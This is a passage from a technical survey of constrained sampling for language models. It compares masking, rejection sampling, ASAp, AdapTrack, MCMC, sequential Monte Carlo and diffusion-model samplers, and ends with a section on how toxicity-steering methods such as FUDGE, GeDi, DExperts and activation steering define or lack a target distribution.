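| Masking with a token count | 100% valid | 100% valid | 100% valid | 100% valid |

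The second method also accounts for how many tokens remain. Before generation starts, it works backwards from the automaton's accepting states to find which states can reach one of them in time. The mask then blocks any token that leads to a state that can't. This guarantees a valid text within the limit if one exists. The slowdown was 10% instead of 8%.

The stricter mask still doesn't correct the proportions, because it treats a token with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a valid ending the same as one that is certain to. It may also force an abrupt ending, such as by closing a sentence halfway through when the limit is near.

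### Text that the model fills in out of order

At each step, a masked diffusion language model predicts a separate token distribution for every masked position from the tokens revealed so far. The sampler draws a token for each of these positions, keeps some of the tokens and masks the rest again. LLaDA usually keeps the tokens with the highest probability, while Dream, another open model, keeps those at the positions where its predictions are least uncertain.

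Blocking tokens separately at each position does not work here, because tokens that are allowed individually may not form a valid string together. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but a sampler that draws the positions independently can produce the invalid string "..".

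In 2025, Suresh and colleagues introduced DINGO, the first constrained decoder with formal guarantees for diffusion language models. It represents the rule as a finite automaton and uses dynamic programming to find the most probable valid block of text under the model's current predictions. The output is guaranteed to be valid, but because DINGO always picks that block, it does not sample valid blocks in proportion to their probabilities.

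Dang and Ermon replace this choice with exact sampling from all valid texts. Their algorithm first works backwards through the positions to calculate, for each automaton state, the total probability of the valid endings. It then draws a path forwards, weighting each choice by that total. Suppose the current predictions for the two-character number are as follows:

| Position | "1" | "." |
|---|---|---|
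| First | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 |

After "1", either second character gives a valid number, so the probability of a valid ending is 1. After ".", only "1" is allowed, so the probability is 0.3. The total probability of a valid string is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the sampler starts with "1" with probability 0.6/0.72, or about 0.83. This is exact conditioning for the current predictions. It's tractable because the predictions treat the positions as independent and the automaton's current state is all that's needed from the earlier characters to check the rest.

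Processing a long text one position at a time is slow on graphics chips, even though each calculation is small. The algorithm therefore draws the automaton's state at the middle of the text first, then splits the two halves the same way, in parallel, and repeats. On 200 function-calling problems, this cut the extra running time from 114% to 4%.

The next table gives results for Dream-7B when it samples at its normal randomness setting, a temperature of 1.

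| Task | Valid outputs, no constraint | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| Function calls in Python format | 4.4% | 2.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 7.6% | 4.7% | 91.9% |
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles | 35.2% | 35.2% | 100% |
| Database queries | 19.3% | 15.5% | 52.1% |
| School mathematics | 54.6% | 15.0% | 38.0% |

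Much of the improvement comes from repairing invalid outputs. The perfect Countdown score was guaranteed because the automaton required correct arithmetic and the right final number. When the model always chose its most likely tokens, far more of its outputs were valid without the constraint, and adding it hardly changed accuracy on database queries (52.7% to 53.0%) or mathematics (39.9% to 40.2%). None of these tests measured whether valid outputs appeared in the right proportions.

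Sampling within a single step may not be exact for database queries. A deterministic automaton would have been too large, so Dang and Ermon used a nondeterministic one, which may accept the same text by several paths. Their sampler gives a text more weight the more paths it has. The method also handles only rules that a finite automaton can express. Other decoders for masked diffusion models handle context-free grammars, but they draw candidates and reject invalid ones, so they may fail to find a valid text within a fixed number of attempts.

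### Why exact steps still give biased texts

Dang and Ermon state that exact sampling from the model's full constrained distribution is intractable, so their method conditions each step separately. In *Twist, Don't Tilt*, Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) prove that these steps, though each is exact, generally combine into a biased result. At each step, the sampler keeps only some of the tokens it has drawn. The network then revises its predictions for the remaining positions, which changes the probability of a valid ending.

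Suppose a letter about a job application must begin with "Unfortunately", and the sampler reveals the later words first. The current predictions treat all positions as independent, so the constraint on the first word has no effect on which later words the sampler draws. The sampler may write that the company is delighted to offer the applicant the job, and then have to put "Unfortunately" in front. Exact conditioning would make a rejection letter more likely from the first sampling step.

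The proof compares two partition sums. Let x be the current partly masked text and x′ the next one. The local partition sum Z(x; x) is the total probability of all valid ways to complete x, under the predictions made at x. The clamped partition sum Z(x′; x) is the total probability of all valid ways to complete x′, with the newly revealed tokens fixed, under the same predictions.

Sampling exactly at each step multiplies the model's own probability of moving from x to x′ by Z(x′; x)/Z(x; x). This resembles the h-transform, which multiplies it by h(x′)/h(x). Over three steps, the factors are

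Z(x₁; x₀)/Z(x₀; x₀) · Z(x₂; x₁)/Z(x₁; x₁) · Z(x₃; x₂)/Z(x₂; x₂).

In the h-transform, the intermediate values cancel. Here they usually don't, because x₁ contributes Z(x₁; x₀) to the numerator and Z(x₁; x₁) to the denominator, and the two come from different predictions. Apart from a constant, the probability of each valid trajectory is therefore wrong by a factor of Z(xₜ; xₜ₋₁)/Z(xₜ; xₜ) for every intermediate text xₜ. If the old predictions underestimate the chance that xₜ leads to a valid ending, the sampler visits xₜ too rarely.

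Thimmaiah and colleagues work through an example with a three-letter text. A valid text is any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last letter is already b, and the network initially gives a and b equal probability in each of the two open positions. The sampler reveals the middle letter next.

| Middle letter | Valid texts | Clamped sum, old predictions | Local sum, new predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
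| a | aab | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| b | abb, bbb | 1 | 1 |

The sampler chooses *a* for the middle letter with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. But once the middle letter is *a*, the network gives the first letter a 90% chance of being *a*, so the correct probability was 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 9/19, or about 0.47. A sampler that ignored the future entirely would have used 1/2, which is closer, so an outdated estimate of h can be worse than none.

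The bias disappears if the model reveals every position in a single step, because there are no intermediate texts. But the model then draws all the tokens independently, whereas running several steps lets later tokens depend on earlier ones. More generally, the bias disappears only if the product of the error factors is the same for every valid trajectory.

### How TWISTER corrects the bias

TWISTER, the method that Thimmaiah and colleagues propose, applies sequential Monte Carlo with Dang and Ermon's sampler as the proposal. After each step except the last, it multiplies a particle's weight by

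Z(x′; x′)/Z(x′; x),

the local sum under the new predictions divided by the clamped sum under the old ones. In the three-letter example, the weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the middle letter is a, and 1 if it is b. The sampler proposes these letters in the ratio 1 to 2, and the weights change the ratio to 1.8 to 2, which is the correct 9 to 10. In the letter example, a particle that offers the applicant the job loses weight as soon as the network sees that "Unfortunately" no longer fits.

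The exact sampler already calculates both sums, so computing the weights requires no trial completions. Every particle also ends in a valid text, so a run cannot fail because all its particles broke the rule. TWISTER therefore guarantees valid text with any number of particles, but it guarantees the right distribution only in the limit of many particles. With one particle, its output is the same as that of Dang and Ermon's sampler.

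To measure the bias, the researchers sorted likely tokens into a few classes and imposed simple patterns on them, such as requiring the text to start with a token from one class. They drew 40,000 ordinary samples from each of six models, kept those that fitted the pattern as a reference, and compared them with 10,000 constrained samples. The models revealed positions in random order over 1 to 16 steps. TWISTER with four or eight particles reduced the total variation distance from the reference, but the paper shows the reduction only in a plot, without figures. Because the reference came from rejection sampling, the test covers only patterns that the models satisfy fairly often.

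A second test used 94 JSON schemas. All outputs from TWISTER, DINGO and Dang and Ermon's sampler were valid JSON, and 98% to 99% also matched their schemas. With Dream-7B-Instruct, Dang and Ermon's sampler took an average of 21 seconds per output, and TWISTER with four particles took 42. The researchers had not optimized their code for speed. They did not measure proportions in this test, so it remains unclear whether a few particles are enough to correct the bias in long structured texts.

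## How can a language model be sampled correctly under a checkable rule?

Masking makes a language model generate valid text in the wrong proportions. Rejection sampling gets the proportions right but may need hundreds or thousands of drafts per output. Several methods aim to combine masking's efficiency with rejection sampling's correct proportions. Most of them use the valid mass, which is the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step and which masking already computes. A low valid mass suggests that an earlier token was a bad choice, because the constraint forbids most of what the model would generate next. The methods differ in how they use this information and in how much computation they need before their outputs are close to the constrained distribution.

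### Rejection with and without a memory

In the SQLite test by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2 of 500 drafts fit the grammar, so rejection sampling would need about 250 complete generations per valid script. They left it out of the comparison because the 100 scripts they wanted as starting inputs for a fuzzer would have taken about 25,000 generations.

A sampler can avoid some of this work by abandoning a draft as soon as no valid text could begin that way, and its outputs remain exact. The constrained adaptive rejection sampling of Parys and colleagues also records each invalid beginning and removes its probability from later drafts. It still discards every invalid draft, so each text it returns is an exact sample. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, it rejected 44% to 62% of its drafts.

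### Reweighting two short texts by hand

Suppose a refund form accepts only "credit note" and "bank transfer". The model starts with "credit" with probability 0.8 and "bank" with probability 0.2. After "credit", it writes "card" with probability 0.9 and "note" with probability 0.1. After "bank", it writes "transfer" with probability 0.8 and "account" with probability 0.2.

| Text | Model | Masking | Valid mass at the second word | Masking × valid mass | Constrained distribution |
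|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit note | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1/3 |
| bank transfer | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 2/3 |

Masking returns "credit note" 80% of the time, although the model is twice as likely to write "bank transfer" as "credit note". Multiplying each text's masked probability by its valid mass recovers the model's probability for that text. Dividing these probabilities by their total, 0.24, gives the constrained distribution.

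A sampler can use importance sampling to apply the same correction without knowing these probabilities in advance. Suppose ten masked samples contain eight credit notes and two bank transfers. Each credit note has a weight of 0.1 and each bank transfer a weight of 0.8, so the totals are 0.8 and 1.6. Drawing one of the ten in proportion to its weight returns "bank transfer" with probability 2/3. This method needs several samples, because a single sample would always be returned, whatever its weight.

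### Learning from earlier samples

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). ASAp stores an estimate of the completion probability h for every prefix. Each estimate starts at 1, so the first sample is an ordinary masked sample. ASAp then works backwards from the tokens that the mask blocked, lowers the estimates for the prefixes that led to them, and uses the new estimates for the next sample.

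If the first sample on the refund form is "credit note", the estimate for "credit" falls from 1 to 0.1. The estimate for "bank" stays at 1, so the next sample starts with "credit" with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 29%. Once the sampler has produced "bank transfer" as well, both estimates are correct and every later sample is drawn from the target distribution. But if "bank transfer" comes first, the estimate for "bank" falls to 0.8 while the estimate for "credit" stays at 1. The next sample starts with "credit" 83% of the time, which is further from the target than under masking.

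ASAp returns only valid texts, and its distribution converges to the target as the number of samples grows. Before converging, the distribution can move further from the target, as in the example. In tests by Park and colleagues, ASAp's outputs were often more probable under the model than those of masking, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. On the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the target than masked samples. ASAp does well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes its slowness to having to discover each possible error, when the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. Storage is also a problem. On a full SQL grammar, Özgü and colleagues waited about 84 minutes for a single sample.

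AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, keeps the same kind of estimates but uses them to revise the text while writing it. In the example of the missing function `matrix_rank`, the sampler has written `matrix_` when the mask blocks `rank`. The update lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps that start with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses a different first token. This usually leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`, the right function.

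Li and colleagues prove that the texts explored during decoding keep the relative probabilities the model gives them. In tests on completing function names, AdapTrack needed on average 20% more model calls than masking in one setting and 60% more in another. On four sets of formal-language problems, its samples were closer to the model's distribution than samples from masking or ASAp, though the gain was small on one set.

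### Rewriting a valid text

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one valid text and changes it repeatedly. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, each step cuts the current text w at a random position, keeps the part before the cut, and writes a new ending with masking. It accepts the new text w′ with probability

min(1, p(w′)·q(w | w′) / (p(w)·q(w′ | w))),

where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. If the step rejects w′, the chain stays at w. The unknown constant ρ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

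If every proposal starts from scratch, the ratio simplifies to the product of valid masses for the new text divided by the same product for the old text. On the refund form, a move from "credit note" to "bank transfer" has a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the chain always accepts it. The chain accepts the reverse move with probability 1/8. The probability of "credit note" starts at 0.8, falls to 0.66 after one step and reaches about 0.35 after ten, close to the correct value of 1/3.

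Every text in the chain is valid. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target decreases steadily towards zero, provided the method sometimes rewrites the whole text. The proof does not establish how many steps are enough for a given grammar. Each step requires up to one full generation, so an output that uses ten steps can take eleven times as much computation as a masked one.

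They compared three ways of choosing the cut: uniformly at random, more often where the model is uncertain, and always at the start. After ten steps on a set of bit-vector problems, their measure of KL divergence was about 2.1, 2.4 and 5.1 times lower, respectively, than for masking. The measure adds the same unknown constant for every method on a problem, so it ranks the methods more reliably than it measures the remaining error. Always cutting at the start worked best, although it reuses nothing from the current text. A likely reason is that much of the damage from masking occurs in the first few tokens, which a new ending cannot repair.

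### Particles with masking as the proposal

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies sequential Monte Carlo to constrained text. The method can use masking to extend each particle, or partial text, by one token. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens at that step, and resamples. This corrects the bias from masking while the text is still being generated. If a particle wrote "credit" and the mask then blocks "card", little probability is left on allowed tokens, so the particle is likely to be dropped.

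In one of their examples, the model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Masking lets the model begin a long word that it then can't finish, as in "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". With sequential Monte Carlo, the text began "it will buy $100B in debt per month". Beam search, which keeps several candidates and looks for the most probable complete text, also avoids unfinished words, but with a wide search it returned just "no". That text has a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but each long text is even less probable.

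*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) adds checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. A fast grammar check goes into the mask. A slow check, such as running a partly written program on a test case, is applied only to the token or line each particle has written, and the result changes that particle's weight. A slow check can return a score instead of a yes or no, so the target can be any tilted distribution.

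The output converges to the target as the number of particles grows. With importance sampling, which applies the weights only at the end, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the masked distribution. A divergence of 10 would require about 22,000 particles, ignoring constants. Resampling during generation often reduces this number. Loula and colleagues found that resampling with a tenth as many particles matched or beat importance sampling in three of four tasks. The slow checks rarely added more than 30 milliseconds per token, so most of the extra computation comes from generating several texts at once.

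### Checking fewer tokens

Standard masking checks every token in the vocabulary against the rule, and the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 entries. Tools for automata and grammars can shortcut this work, but no shortcut exists when the rule is an arbitrary program. Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of the checks by drawing a token from the model first and checking only that token. If it breaks the rule, the sampler excludes it and draws again from the remaining tokens. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as with masking.

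The difficulty is that sequential Monte Carlo also needs the valid mass, and the sampler no longer adds it up. An estimate is enough if it is correct on average. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling obtains one by continuing until it has accepted a second token, which serves only for the estimate. If r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number rejected in both rounds, the estimate is

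(1 − r)/(n + 1).

After "credit" on the refund form, the true valid mass is 0.1. With probability 0.9, the sampler draws "card" first, rejects it, and then accepts "note" twice, which gives an estimate of 0.1/2 = 0.05. With probability 0.09, it draws "note", "card" and "note", which gives 1/2. With probability 0.01, it draws "note" twice, which gives 1. The average estimate is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1, which equals the true mass, but a single estimate can be far off. This variation adds noise to the particle weights, which averages out with more particles.

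The number of checks depends on how many forbidden tokens are each about as likely as all the permitted tokens combined. If the permitted tokens have 99% of the probability, one check is usually enough to find a permitted one, even when 100,000 others are forbidden. The method therefore runs faster with a model that already tends to follow the rule. It reduces the number of checks but not the number of model calls, so it helps most when the rule is slow to evaluate.

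### Predicting how a text will end

Masking is a weak proposal because it doesn't take h into account, and a proposal that approximates h would need fewer particles. The language model is too complicated for us to calculate h exactly, but we may be able to do so for a simpler model that imitates it.

Ctrl-G, published in 2024, uses a hidden Markov model to guide a language model toward text that satisfies the rule. A hidden Markov model generates one token from each hidden state, and each state depends only on the previous one. If the rule is a finite automaton, Ctrl-G can work backwards through all pairs of hidden state and automaton state to compute exactly how likely the hidden Markov model is to satisfy the rule. It then reweights the language model's tokens by this probability. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the result doesn't converge to the constrained distribution, because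 the hidden Markov model's errors remain in the output.

Dang and colleagues remove these errors by using the approximation only as a proposal and correcting it with particle weights. Their method works with nondeterministic automata, which can be far smaller than deterministic ones. Their automaton for SQL had about 32,000 states, while the deterministic equivalent did not fit in memory. Nondeterministic automata are biased towards texts that several paths accept, and the particle weights correct this bias too.

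Preparation takes about two hours on one H100 GPU to generate two million samples, and up to three more hours to train the hidden Markov model. Generation then takes 3 to 10 times as long as it does without a constraint, depending on the size of the hidden model, while masking takes 1.1 times as long. That is a lot of computation for a better proposal. On a set of database questions, four particles with the smallest hidden model gave 67.9% accuracy, while eight particles with ordinary masking gave 67.2%. If the slowdown is similar on that task, the eight masked particles take less computation.

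In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues published a way to approximate h with much less computation, using a small model fit to 1,000 unconstrained drafts. The model uses the parser state that masking tools already maintain and any half-written word. After "(bv", for instance, the parser has registered only the bracket, but the half-written "bv" limits the possible operators to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`.

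Training takes at most five minutes per grammar. A simple version using logistic regression came closer to the target than masking on 12 of 14 bit-vector grammars and 3 of 4 database queries. It took 2.5 seconds per text on the bit-vector grammars, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was probably faster than masking because its texts were shorter.

This method has some error however long it runs. Two texts can leave the parser in the same state and still have very different chances of a valid ending, because the language model's predictions also depend on their content. The method also needs some valid drafts to learn from, and with the SQLite grammar, about four in 1,000 would be valid. Both limits would matter less if the learned correction were used as a proposal for sequential Monte Carlo.

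### Guarantees and costs side by side

In the table, "valid" refers to texts that reach the end marker. Of the methods that use masking, only the one by Dang and colleagues also guarantees that a text finishes within a token limit.

| Method | Valid outputs | Distributional guarantee | Extra model calls | Rules supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Always | Exact | 1/ρ generations per output on average | Any check on a finished text |
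| ASAp | Always | In the limit of many samples | None per sample, but early samples are biased | Grammars |
| AdapTrack | Always | Correct ratios among explored texts | 20% to 60% in its main test | Any rule that can test a partial text |
| MCMC | Always | In the limit of many steps | Up to one generation per step | Grammars and other rules that masking can enforce |
| SMC with masking | Always | In the limit of many particles | One generation per extra particle | A fast rule for the mask, plus any slower check or score |
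| SMC with adaptive weighted rejection | Always | In the limit of many particles | One generation per extra particle, with fewer rule checks | Any rule that can test a partial text |
| SMC with a hidden Markov model | Always, within the token limit | In the limit of many particles | One generation per extra particle, each 3 to 10 times slower | Finite automata |
| Parser-based correction | Always | None | 1,000 drafts, once per grammar | Grammars with an incremental parser |

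### Does the correction give better answers?

Loula and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they added the parts of their method one at a time. The tasks were to state a robot's goal in a planning language, design drug-like molecules, write Python for data analysis and write database queries. All but the Python task used eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and each run had ten particles. The molecule column gives a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1, and the others give accuracy. Some Python cells are empty because that task had no grammar.

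| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.3% | 0.13 | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Masking | 8.6% | 0.19 | – | 55.9% |
| Masking and weights | 8.3% | 0.23 | – | 59.7% |
| Masking, weights and resampling | 40.1% | 0.21 | – | 59.6% |
| Masking and slow check | 28.9% | 0.39 | – | 58.1% |
| Masking, slow check and weights | 25.7% | 0.40 | 34.6% | 61.8% |
| All parts | 41.9% | 0.58 | 40.7% | 62.0% |

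Using weights to correct the bias of masking raised accuracy on database queries by about four points, with or without the slow check. It made no significant difference on goals, and it helped on molecules only without the slow check. Adding the slow check often helped more than the weights did, so improving the rule can help more than sampling more accurately under the old one. Resampling made the largest difference on goals. Since resampling does not change the target distribution, ten particles evidently approximated it poorly without this step.

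The weights can help only if the model tends to assign higher probability to better texts among the valid ones. Loula and colleagues measured this as the correlation between an answer's total weight and its score. With the grammar alone and no resampling, the correlation was 0.81 for database queries and 0.14 for goals, which fits the pattern in the table.

The gains are much larger when the model's most likely answer is forbidden and begins the same way as poor alternatives. Li and colleagues tested this case with 419 functions from the machine-learning library TensorFlow that are available only under longer names in a newer version. On the newer version, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed 7% of the calls correctly without a constraint, 18% with masking and 55% with AdapTrack. Even with ten masked samples per call, at least one was correct in only 50% of cases, which is below AdapTrack's rate with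 a single attempt. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the corresponding single-attempt rates were 22%, 36% and 49%.

The benefit is smaller on ordinary programming problems. With a checker that enforces correct types, AdapTrack raised Qwen's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 64.2% with masking to 69.2%, but raised StarCoder2's only from 37.1% to 37.7%, the same as its score with no constraint. On the MBPP benchmark, StarCoder2 did best without the constraint, scoring 56.7% compared with 54.4% for AdapTrack and 52.1% for masking. Li and colleagues attribute this to the checker, which evidently rejects some working programs, and sampling more faithfully under the same rule can't recover them.

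Masking was also slightly ahead in one comparison by Dang and colleagues. With a single particle, weights could not correct the hidden Markov model's errors, and it answered 56.2% of the database questions correctly, compared with 59.8% for masking. With eight particles, the hidden Markov model scored 69.1% and masking 67.2%. The number of particles therefore mattered more than the proposal, and with 500 questions a gap of two points may be chance. On function calls in JSON, 16 particles gave 69.7% with masking and 71.6% with the largest hidden Markov model. Nearly 5% of the masked outputs ran out of tokens before they were complete, so some of that gap reflects invalid outputs rather than wrong proportions among valid ones.

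Fuzzing depends on variety, so it should benefit more directly from correct proportions. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues gave a fuzzer 100 starting inputs from each method and ran it five times for an hour each. In SQLite it reached 28.3% of the code branches with inputs from masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best MCMC variant after ten steps. After two steps, MCMC did about as well as masking. But of the three MCMC variants, the one with the best coverage was furthest from the target distribution, so some of the gain must come from something other than faithful sampling. Rewriting the uncertain parts of a text may produce variations that suit a fuzzer.

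Particle methods can also lower quality. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. For translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language, masking and taking the most likely allowed token at each step scored 0.339 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Importance sampling with ten particles scored 0.302 and sequential Monte Carlo 0.236. On finding names in news text, sequential Monte Carlo did better than masking, scoring 0.578 to 0.434. These runs also weighted the particles by other criteria, such as how well an output covered the words of the source, so they did not target the model's constrained distribution. A badly chosen criterion could explain the poor translations.

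Tuccio and colleagues' method instead changes the model, using reinforcement learning on its own grammatical outputs. It rewards outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which that model can reconstruct the input. With ordinary masking after training, the model scored 0.554 on glosses and 0.577 on names, using one generation per answer. The trained model doesn't preserve the original model's relative probabilities, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best translation.

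## What do safety steering methods for language models sample from?

The methods for text described so far mostly rely on a program that determines which tokens are still allowed partway through a text. No such program exists for a constraint like "not toxic", because a grammar can't separate insults from jokes, and a polite opening may still lead to an insult. But a classifier can score the finished text, which is enough to define a target distribution. The constrained distribution keeps only texts whose score passes a threshold, while a tilted distribution multiplies each text's probability by the classifier's probability that it is harmless. Some safety methods approximate one of these targets, and others have no target.

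### Predicting the verdict on a finished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier on unfinished texts. Texts labelled for the desired attribute are cut off after every token, and each fragment gets the label of its full text. If the texts come from the language model itself, the best prediction for a fragment is the completion probability h, as in the regression method of Guo and colleagues. FUDGE multiplies the probability of each candidate token by the classifier's prediction for the text extended by that token, then rescales, so it follows the h-transform with an estimate in place of h. If the training texts come from another source, the classifier estimates the probability that a continuation from that source, rather than from the model, would have the attribute.

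In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. The classifiers learned from ten million passages that GPT-2 had written. The model never succeeded without help, but it succeeded 21% of the time after fine-tuning and 44% with FUDGE. (Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker 45% of the time.)

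In the couplet test, FUDGE broke the rule in more than half of its attempts. Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot fully guarantee the attribute, because its classifier makes errors and it considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. For couplets, it also multiplied separate predictions for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, which is correct only if the three are independent given the text so far.

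### Multiplying one token at a time

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a second language model that writes toxic or harmless text depending on a code at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the same text under the two codes give the probability that the text is harmless. Scoring every candidate token takes only two passes through the second model, which made GeDi more than 30 times faster than an earlier method that used gradients.

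If the second model exactly matched the main model's own toxic and harmless texts, this probability would be h again. But GeDi raises it to a power greater than one, so it steers away from openings whose outcome is merely uncertain, as strong guidance does in diffusion models. It also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text, so evidence no longer accumulates across tokens. If each of 20 tokens favours "harmless" by a factor of 1.2, the combined odds should be 38 to 1, but the division reduces them to 1.2 to 1 (before a learned scaling factor). A filter then removes more tokens. Krause and colleagues call the weighting and the filter heuristics. In their experiments, GeDi always chose the top-ranked token, so it returned one fixed text per prompt instead of sampling.

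Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one small model on harmless comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). Given the text so far, u, the probability of the next token v is proportional to

p(v | u) · (p₊(v | u) / p₋(v | u))^α,

where p₊ is the expert, p₋ is the anti-expert and α sets the strength. The sampler rescales these products to sum to one at every step.

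This rescaling changes the distribution over whole texts. For example, a model might write two-word reviews that start with "Utter" or "Great" equally often. After "Utter", it writes "rubbish" 95% of the time and "joy" 5%. The expert gives "rubbish" 5% and "joy" 95%, while the anti-expert, which has not learned the phrase, gives each word 50%. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is then 0.1 for "rubbish" and 1.9 for "joy". The two agree everywhere else, so the ratio there is 1. The table uses α = 1, and its last column shows exact conditioning on the absence of "rubbish".

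| Text | Model | Product at each step | Product over whole texts | Constrained distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utter rubbish | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Utter joy | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Great show | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Great songs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

After "Utter", the products are 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, which total only 0.19. The low total indicates that "Utter" was a bad start, but rescaling divides by 0.19 and removes that information. As a result, "Utter rubbish" appears three times as often as it would if the sampler multiplied the ratios over whole texts and rescaled once. Local masking has the same error, but uses a mask instead of the ratios.

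The product over whole texts is not always a good target either. If the anti-expert assigned "rubbish" a probability of 99% instead of 50%, the ratio for "joy" would be 95 and "Utter joy" would make up 82% of the whole-text distribution, a problem that exact conditioning never has.

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the error from rescaling at each step. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to combinations of language models and finds significant differences between the two ways of scoring texts. For combinations that favour texts on which the models agree, approximating the whole-text distribution more closely also improved task results.

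DExperts reduced toxicity in a test that generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
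| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

An anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. However, rejection sampling would have been a strong competitor. If all prompts carried the same risk, a 52% chance of at least one toxic text among 25 would mean that only about 3% of single texts were toxic. Rejection sampling with the same classifier would then need barely more than one draft per text on average.

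### Adding a vector to the hidden state

Activation steering changes the numbers that a network computes internally, called activations or the hidden state. The developer runs the model on safe and unsafe examples, averages the activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one. During generation, the method adds the resulting vector d to the hidden state a:

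a′ = a + s·d,

where s is the steering strength. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes this version as a baseline, applied at layer 20. Its own method instead learns safety boundaries and uses them as constraints on the hidden state, so they constrain the text only indirectly.

The steered network still gives a probability for every next token, so it samples from some distribution, but no preference function G defines that distribution in advance. Changing the layer, the examples or the strength changes the distribution, and there is no criterion for which one is correct. Because the method has no target distribution, more computation can't bring the samples closer to one. A developer could choose a target separately and use the steered network as the proposal in sequential Monte Carlo, since the importance weights require only token probabilities from the proposal.

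Some recent work gives steering a target, but not one over whole texts. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* that many methods implicitly increase the density ratio of desired to undesired activations. They derive this goal from a well-defined optimization problem, but its distributions are over hidden states. *First-Order Steering* (2026) trains its method to match a next-token target that combines the log-probabilities of the original and steered models in a weighted sum. It rescales this target after every prefix, so whole texts are subject to the same error as in DExperts.

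In practice, developers choose the steering strength by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that weak steering has no meaningful effect and strong steering degrades performance. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), one of the better vectors had only a narrow range of useful strengths.

| Strength | Texts with the intended behaviour | Degenerate texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0% |
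| 4 | 16% | 0% |
| 6 | 53% | 0% |
| 8 | 85% | 2% |
| 10 | 91% | 29% |
| 12 | 74% | 77% |

With another vector at strength 12, 63% of the texts showed the intended behaviour, but 99% of all texts were degenerate, so most of those that showed the behaviour were useless.

Steering can also harm answers that needed no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers only when the hidden state falls on the wrong side of a learned boundary. Steering Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion largely preserved its abilities, but steering it towards honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, by 16 points because neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of the boundary. Exact conditioning changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − ρ, the share of the model's original answers that break the rule, so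 it could cause such a drop only if that share were at least 16%.

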